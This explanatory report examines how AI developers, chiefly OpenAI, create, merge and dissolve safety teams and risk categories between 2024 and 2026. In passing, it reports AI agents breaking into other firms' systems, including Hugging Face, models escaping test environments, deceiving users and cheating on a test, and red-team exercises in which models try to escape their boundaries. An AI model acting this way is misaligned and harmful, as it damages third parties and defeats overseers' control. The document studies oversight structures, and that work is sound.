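The new test gave the subject that role. OpenAI still didn't make the subject a tracked category, and probably couldn't have without loosening its severity condition. It also didn't name a team responsible for the test. The work needs clinicians to define a good reply, policy staff to write the rule, and researchers to train the model, so several teams may share it. Outside the framework, OpenAI has continued to protect vulnerable users. Its list of recent posts, *Safety*, includes a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from 30 October 2026.

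Model welfare is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what their developers should do if they might. Anthropic hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on this in 2024, before it announced a research programme in April 2025. Model welfare doesn't fit the usual scheme of misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risk, because the AI system would be the one harmed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it, so there is no required test that could show the programme is needed.

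### New subjects at the Anthropic Institute

When Anthropic announced its Institute in March 2026, it said the unit would "incubate new teams" and was already forecasting AI progress and studying the effects of powerful AI on the legal system. Anthropic called these two projects "efforts", so they may not have been full teams yet.

Matt Botvinick led Anthropic's work on AI and the rule of law from the start. He had been a senior research director at Google DeepMind and then a resident fellow at Yale Law School. Anthropic did not name anyone for the forecasting work in the announcement. It also hired Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, into its existing Economic Research team to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity.

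None of this work began with a tracked risk category. Forecasting is a method rather than a type of harm, and it could help every other team, for example by warning testers that a model will soon cross a threshold. Legal disruption is closer to a structural risk, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave out. The Institute could hire for both subjects without a category, but if a legal scholar there finds a serious problem, no published threshold would oblige Anthropic to act on it.

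### Agent incidents and internal deployment

After AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly announced new procedures rather than new teams. OpenAI's included a misalignment procedure for incidents and safety reviews before employees use a model. OpenAI named no new team when it described those reviews in November.

Some of the new testing needs few extra people. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. People still have to design these exercises and repair what the models break. OpenAI's news page lists its October post on detecting misalignment under Security rather than Safety. This may mean that security staff do much of this work, but a website label is weak evidence.

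Outside organizations also provide some of the new capacity. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked its agreements with the four assessors partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A political commitment therefore helped bring in new testers without a change to the company's list of tracked categories.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework already applied to important agents that only its employees used, if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. But more than a year later, the new monitoring wasn't running on the model that attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported that this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company may have considered a benchmark run different from internal deployment.

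OpenAI also changed its categories of risk in the Model Spec in October. The earlier version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version combines the first two as failures that originate with the model, and separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers. He would have kept misaligned goals separate from errors, which makes sense for a company that divides its staff by the same categories, since the two problems need different fixes. OpenAI hasn't announced any team changes to match the new list, and the Model Spec is mainly a guide to how models should behave.

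### Which came first

The table gives the earliest known date on which each company named the subject in a framework, test or public programme. People may have worked on it privately before then.

| Subject and company | Named | Which came first | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, OpenAI | December 2023, within autonomy; April 2025, separately | Category | New brief for Scandinaro by August 2026 |
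| Misalignment, Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Team | New duty for ASAT |
| Model welfare, Anthropic | April 2025 | Researcher, hired in 2024 | Research programme |
| Harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Some research, then the category | New work for existing teams |
| Emotional reliance, OpenAI | October 2025 | Researchers | New launch test; no team named |
| Forecasting and the legal system, Anthropic | March 2026 | Staff, with no tracked category | Efforts within the Institute |
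| Harmful manipulation, OpenAI | May 2026 | Investigators of influence operations | Monitoring after release; no new team named |
| Harmful manipulation, xAI | June 2026 | Category | Only a line in a document, as far as is known |
| Agent incidents, OpenAI | August 2026 | Existing security and research staff | New procedures; no new team named |

In most of these cases, developers had people working on a risk before they made it a category. They often hire a researcher because a subject seems interesting or urgent, and only later decide whether it belongs in a test or a framework. Self-improvement at OpenAI is the clearest case of a category that came before its specialized staff, though the Preparedness team already existed. At xAI the category also came first, but it isn't known whether any staff followed.

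### Whether naming a category creates capacity

AI self-improvement is the best evidence that naming a risk category can attract staff to work on it. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category in April 2025. The category then appeared in Altman's description of the Preparedness job and in advertisements for well-paid research jobs, and it finally became a separate area with its own leader. A manager hiring for a tracked category can point out that the company has promised to test for it before every major release. Shah and Farquhar make a similar argument about Google, saying that its framework was particularly useful for getting probes into production, a complicated change that the company had to start well before it needed the protection.

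There is also good evidence that companies mostly give new labels to work already under way. In the 2025 post announcing its tracked categories, OpenAI described them as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) likewise described the company as continuing to monitor self-improvement. ASAT worked on misalignment long before the framework had a section on it, and much of OpenAI's self-improvement job would also have fit the Superalignment team.

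The timing also weakens the case that naming the category led to the hiring. OpenAI's known hiring for self-improvement came between eight months and a year after it introduced the category, and models became much better at programming in the meantime. Shivam connects the May advertisement to AI systems that increasingly write and correct software, including the software used to develop them. OpenAI might have hired the same people for that reason even if self-improvement had remained part of autonomy.

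Relabelling can still matter. With OpenAI's standard test for emotional reliance, the people who decide on a launch at least see a result. Naming the subject probably increased the existing researchers' influence more than their number. Relabelling may not have this effect everywhere. xAI's framework, for example, lists manipulation but doesn't describe any test whose result someone would have to report.

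Future thresholds may depend less on risk categories. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of overall capability. It would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If developers adopted this approach, they would need monitoring researchers at every threshold, while a biology team would still have to show separately that a model was dangerous in its field.

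## What happened when teams were dissolved or merged

A company can keep a risk category after closing the team that worked on it. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that dealt with the long-term future of AI. In July 2026, it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denies this.

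A team's closure does not by itself show that its work ended, because the staff may continue the work under another manager. The work may also stop while the team keeps its name. For each change, it helps to ask what reason OpenAI gave, where the staff went, who took over the work, what the company continued to publish, and what authority disappeared.

### Superalignment

OpenAI closed Superalignment, its team for controlling superintelligence, in May 2024. Its co-leader Ilya Sutskever left that week, and Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned soon after. Wired reported the closure before Leike publicly explained why he had resigned, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI said it was integrating the remaining members into its wider research.

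Some of the team's roughly 25 members moved to other OpenAI teams, but Leike went to Anthropic. TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024) reported that same month that he would lead a new team there. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed him in August, according to the newsletter Obsolete. So within three months, OpenAI had lost both of Superalignment's leaders and the most obvious person to replace them.

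Alignment research continued. The study of scheming that OpenAI published with Apollo Research in September 2025 is close to work that Superalignment had planned. The goal of solving the main technical problems within four years seems to have lapsed. Other teams were doing some of Superalignment's research by 2026, as Zico Kolter testified, but OpenAI has not publicly given any of them that deadline.

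The team also lost its claim on compute, which OpenAI had never fully honoured, and a leader senior enough to argue for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that his worries predated the boardroom crisis of November 2023, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He admitted that he could not see what went on behind the scenes. If he was right, the closure came late in a decline that had little to do with how OpenAI sorted its risks.

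### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. His departure is the closest thing to a public explanation for the team's dissolution. Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his view of the company's readiness, but he considered the remaining gaps large enough to justify spending the rest of his career on AI policy.

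At least one of his close colleagues left soon after, believing that the same goals would be easier to pursue from outside OpenAI. This researcher had worked on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI took over the work on sentience.

Policy research is hard to trace after a team closes because much of it is advice. But the closure left OpenAI without a team whose job included judging the company. Kokotajlo had complained before the closure that OpenAI's lobbying staff influenced what was "appropriate to publish", so the team may already have had little freedom.

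Accounts differ on the purpose of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. Sam Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, and OpenAI had closed it by February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which sounds more like internal communication than research. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, used OpenAI's description of a team that kept AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". It seems doubtful that the team was the successor to Superalignment, as Gizmodo thought, because it had only seven employees and nothing in these accounts suggests that it ran experiments.

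All seven moved to other jobs at OpenAI, and Achiam became chief futurist. He left in July 2026, after about five months in that post. It is unclear why OpenAI closed the team, who inherited its work or whether the team ever had any say over a product. The case provides almost no evidence about risk categories, because the team focused on a mission rather than a kind of harm.

### Safety under a research vice president

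The July 2026 change affected far more people. Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff saw a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

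Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Zeff, he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is an argument about scheduling. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a separate safety department has less time for each one. Moving the department closer to training is one remedy, and slowing releases would be another. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have claimed that misuse and misalignment had merged, or that safety and research faced the same problems.

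*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. Either the earlier merger didn't solve the problem or OpenAI had partly undone it.

Apart from Heidecke, the staff and their work stayed where they were. The loss of authority is harder to judge. The most senior person whose only job was safety now reported to Glaese, who also had research to deliver. But Glaese already led alignment, and an executive with both jobs may have more power to impose a delay on a training run than a safety head who has to ask for one. That summer she publicly defended OpenAI's holds on training.

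Sandhini Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, but it's unclear whether she still did when she left. OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a successor. Because the company's formal process runs through that group, her departure without a named successor could matter more than who reports to Glaese.

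The Hugging Face attack began just as the reorganization became public. Axios cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" when the company discovered the breaches. But the first warning signs had come in May and June, so the reorganization can explain why OpenAI missed them only if it was already disrupting the staff's work by then.

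### Preparedness and its leaders

Preparedness changed leaders often.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to mid-2024 | Aleksander Madry | AI reasoning |
| Until about spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Internship on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | No permanent head known; OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 | – |
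| February to about July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Recursive self-improvement |
| From August 2026 | None named; separate leads report to Saachi Jain | – |

Candela's move became public in April 2025. He wrote that he had become an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams so that he could build things again after years in management. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that he had been closely involved in writing the new Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved "in some capacity". OpenAI published the framework the same day, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment.

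The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group. This may explain how the company managed without a permanent head of Preparedness for most of a year. The group reviewed the evidence, specialists ran the tests, and releases continued. This arrangement also means that Preparedness had become somewhat less distinct well before the Financial Times reported its end.

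None of the team's three known heads seems to have held the job for much more than a year, and all three moved to other work inside OpenAI. This fits better with a company that found other uses for good researchers and didn't treat the post as one it had to keep filled than with safety leaders resigning in protest.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company described the change as "streamlining". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing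 for catastrophic AI risks* reported that the decision came only days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement word for word (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), so the two outlets are not independent sources. TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

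Both accounts describe separate leads for separate risks, and neither includes a current head of Preparedness. They disagree about whether those leads and their staff still make up a team. Both sides could be sincere, because "team" can mean different things. Three groups that share a name and a manager are a team on an organization chart, but if they sit in different departments and rarely plan together, an employee could reasonably say that the team no longer existed.

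Other coverage doesn't settle the question. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (October 2026) refers to Preparedness in the present tense as the area that tests for cyber and biological dangers, but it doesn't discuss the dispute and may be repeating an old description of the team. TNW also wrote that Leike had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the Italian news agency Adnkronos' version of the story, dates his remark to 2024. That date fits the words Leike posted when he resigned, so the remark isn't evidence about Preparedness in 2026.

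The leads that OpenAI described match the tracked categories in its April 2025 framework exactly.

| Category in the framework | Status | Lead mentioned in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Yes, unnamed |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Yes, unnamed |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Yes, unnamed; Scandinaro is the obvious candidate |
| Nuclear and radiological; autonomous replication | Research Categories | No |

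OpenAI probably did divide the work by risk category. The Financial Times reported separate owners for biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI issued its statement, and Scandinaro had moved to self-improvement. This evidence makes it less likely that the match with the published list comes only from the statement's wording, which a press office might have based on the list to reassure people. If the division is real, the categories influenced the structure more after the change than before it, because OpenAI went from one team for the whole list to one lead for each tracked category.

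This arrangement leaves no obvious owner for risks that aren't on the list. In 2023 OpenAI had asked Preparedness to look for severe risks that nobody had listed yet. A head of biology or cybersecurity has little reason to do that, so the job would fall to Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems, or to the Safety Advisory Group, which mostly reviews evidence that other people bring to it. OpenAI may well have assigned the job to someone, but the August statement doesn't mention it.

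### Changes since October 2026

The most notable change later in the autumn was Madry's return to OpenAI, which he had left in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy. On 19 October he announced that he was coming back because AI had entered "a different regime" of progress. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to work on the pace and implications of that progress and how they should affect the company's strategy, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Altman thanked him for taking on the "safety and security challenges" of superintelligence.

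Neither Madry nor Pachocki gave a formal title for Madry's role. As far as is known, he works with the chief scientist and not under Glaese or Jain, so his return did not restore the old post. His subject is closer to that of AGI Readiness, which OpenAI had closed two years earlier. As a senior researcher working with the chief scientist, he probably has better access to decisions than Brundage's team did, but no one has announced a team under him.

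OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October and brought in four outside assessors in November. The assessors could supply some of the independence that a safety team loses when it reports to research. But according to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might leave an employee who has doubts about a manager with little protection.

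When OpenAI described its release reviews in November, it didn't mention Preparedness among the bodies that oversee them. The company had no obvious reason to list every team, so the omission is only slight evidence for the Financial Times' version.

### The case for distributed teams and for a central one

TNW criticized the change but also set out the case for spreading the work. A central risk team's warnings can go unheeded because the staff who write the assessments don't build the models. A cyber specialist who sits with the engineers hears early that a new model has become good at finding software flaws, and can get a safeguard into the product without first persuading another department to make room for it. Many other companies have spread out their security work in the same way.

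Google DeepMind's experience supports part of this, since its frontier safety work also spread to product teams. But Google kept ASAT as a group of specialists, so it had both arrangements.

The case for a central team combines two arguments that people often conflate. The first is that a central team can see risks that span several specialties. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, cooperation between agents and cheating on a test, and specialists in any one of these could have regarded it as somebody else's problem. The second is that a central team can be independent of product goals. A biology lead whose manager has a launch deadline may hesitate to ask for another month of testing. TNW added that with a named team, regulators and reporters know afterwards whom to ask.

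A safety team can have a broad view of the risks without being independent, as a central team reporting to the head of product would. A biologist who reported directly to the board would be independent but have a narrow view. After July 2026, OpenAI had some of both advantages. Its leads shared a manager, Jain, who could compare their results, but she reported to an executive who was also responsible for research.

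### Tests and papers before and after each change

If either arrangement were clearly better, the work itself might show it.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closes, May 2024 | Experiments in which a weaker model controls a stronger one (December 2023) | Study of scheming with Apollo Research (September 2025) |
| Preparedness without a permanent head, from spring 2025 | About a week to test GPT-4o (May 2024) | Ratings of o3 and o4-mini in every tracked category (April 2025); outside tests of GPT-5 |
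| Safety under research, and Preparedness reorganized, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 released in early July, despite some worrying misaligned behaviour | Critical rating for Astra (September); two updates to safety documents for GPT-6 models (October) |

The table leaves out AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, whose output is too hard to identify.

OpenAI continued to publish safety work. Between 7 October and 9 November 2026, the items on the safety page of its newsroom included safety updates for three models, a post on detecting misalignment, a new Model Spec and a report on covert influence or fraud operations that used AI. This is roughly what one would expect from a company with working teams for testing, alignment and investigations.

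A count of publications can't show much more than that. Papers appear months after the work, so a team's last papers can come out after it has closed. The company also chooses what to publish. A central team's closure is most likely to end work that outsiders never see, such as Preparedness's monthly reports to the leadership and the board.

OpenAI's decisions are more informative. On 6 August, about a week after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It could therefore still raise an alarm, at least while the same people and tests were in place. TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. OpenAI announced a pause in training on 18 August, the day the article was corrected, and disclosed another in September. By that standard, the structure has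 done reasonably well.

The speed of the safeguards is consistent with the argument for distributed teams. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a limited release in four weeks. But it had also put much of the company's attention on the problem and had a valuable product to sell, so the structure doesn't fully explain the speed. Critics of the structure would also predict a fast release.

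The central team's record is not very encouraging either. Preparedness was new, well known and under a prominent leader when OpenAI gave it about a week to test GPT-4o. By all accounts it still existed in June 2026, when no one connected the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. It may not deserve much blame for that, because its job was to measure what models could do, not to handle incidents. But a central team is meant to ensure that someone has the overall view needed to connect such warnings.

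OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the new structure, which is evidence against the fear that safety staff inside a research organization can't hold back a product. But this was one decision, made in a month when regulators and the press were watching OpenAI closely. A better test would be how OpenAI handles a similar model in a year with less outside scrutiny.

The evidence doesn't favour either structure by much. Time to test and a manager who listens seem to have mattered more than whether the testers were on one team. A central team's absence is noticeable, which is an advantage the record can't capture. By contrast, if OpenAI quietly stopped having a lead for biology, outsiders might not find out for months.

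### Why OpenAI made the changes

OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness as the people who ran them left, so the departure of leaders explains those two changes fairly well. It is a poor explanation for the others. Achiam was still at OpenAI when the company closed Mission Alignment, Scandinaro stayed after the change to Preparedness, and Zeff describes Heidecke's exit as following the reorganization. Even in the first two cases, the departures themselves need explaining, because Leike said he left partly over how OpenAI treated his team's work.

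Pressure to release products is a better-supported explanation, since some of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Chen attributed the July merger to the pace of training and release. TNW reported that Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company had closed its video app, Sora. If OpenAI had regarded safety as a side quest too, it would probably have cut safety jobs, but none of the accounts of July and August describes safety layoffs.

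OpenAI was also preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, though ETV Bharat reported that the listing might slip from 2026 to 2027. Twelve executives, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, had left in 2026 by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cites. An unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The departure of so many commercial executives suggests that OpenAI wasn't singling out safety.

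A stock market listing could give OpenAI reasons both to close safety teams and to keep them. Investors like a simple structure, but they don't like news that a company has closed its catastrophe team weeks after its models attacked another firm. That may be one reason OpenAI denied the report so firmly. Preparations for a listing in 2026 or 2027 explain little of what the company did in 2024.

Some teams may also have been dissolved or merged because their risk categories were no longer distinct. Superalignment was founded on the idea that superintelligence was a separate problem from the safety of current models. By 2026 current models were deceiving users, escaping test environments and helping to build their successors, so a team focused on the far future would have had trouble separating its work from work on current models. If so, it makes sense that alignment and product safety were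 both put under Glaese. ASAT moved towards Gemini for much the same reason.

This explanation fits 2026 much better than 2024, when OpenAI closed Superalignment and existing models were still far from the ones Leike worried about. It doesn't fit Preparedness at all, because OpenAI kept biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement as separate categories and apparently found them distinct enough to give each its own lead.
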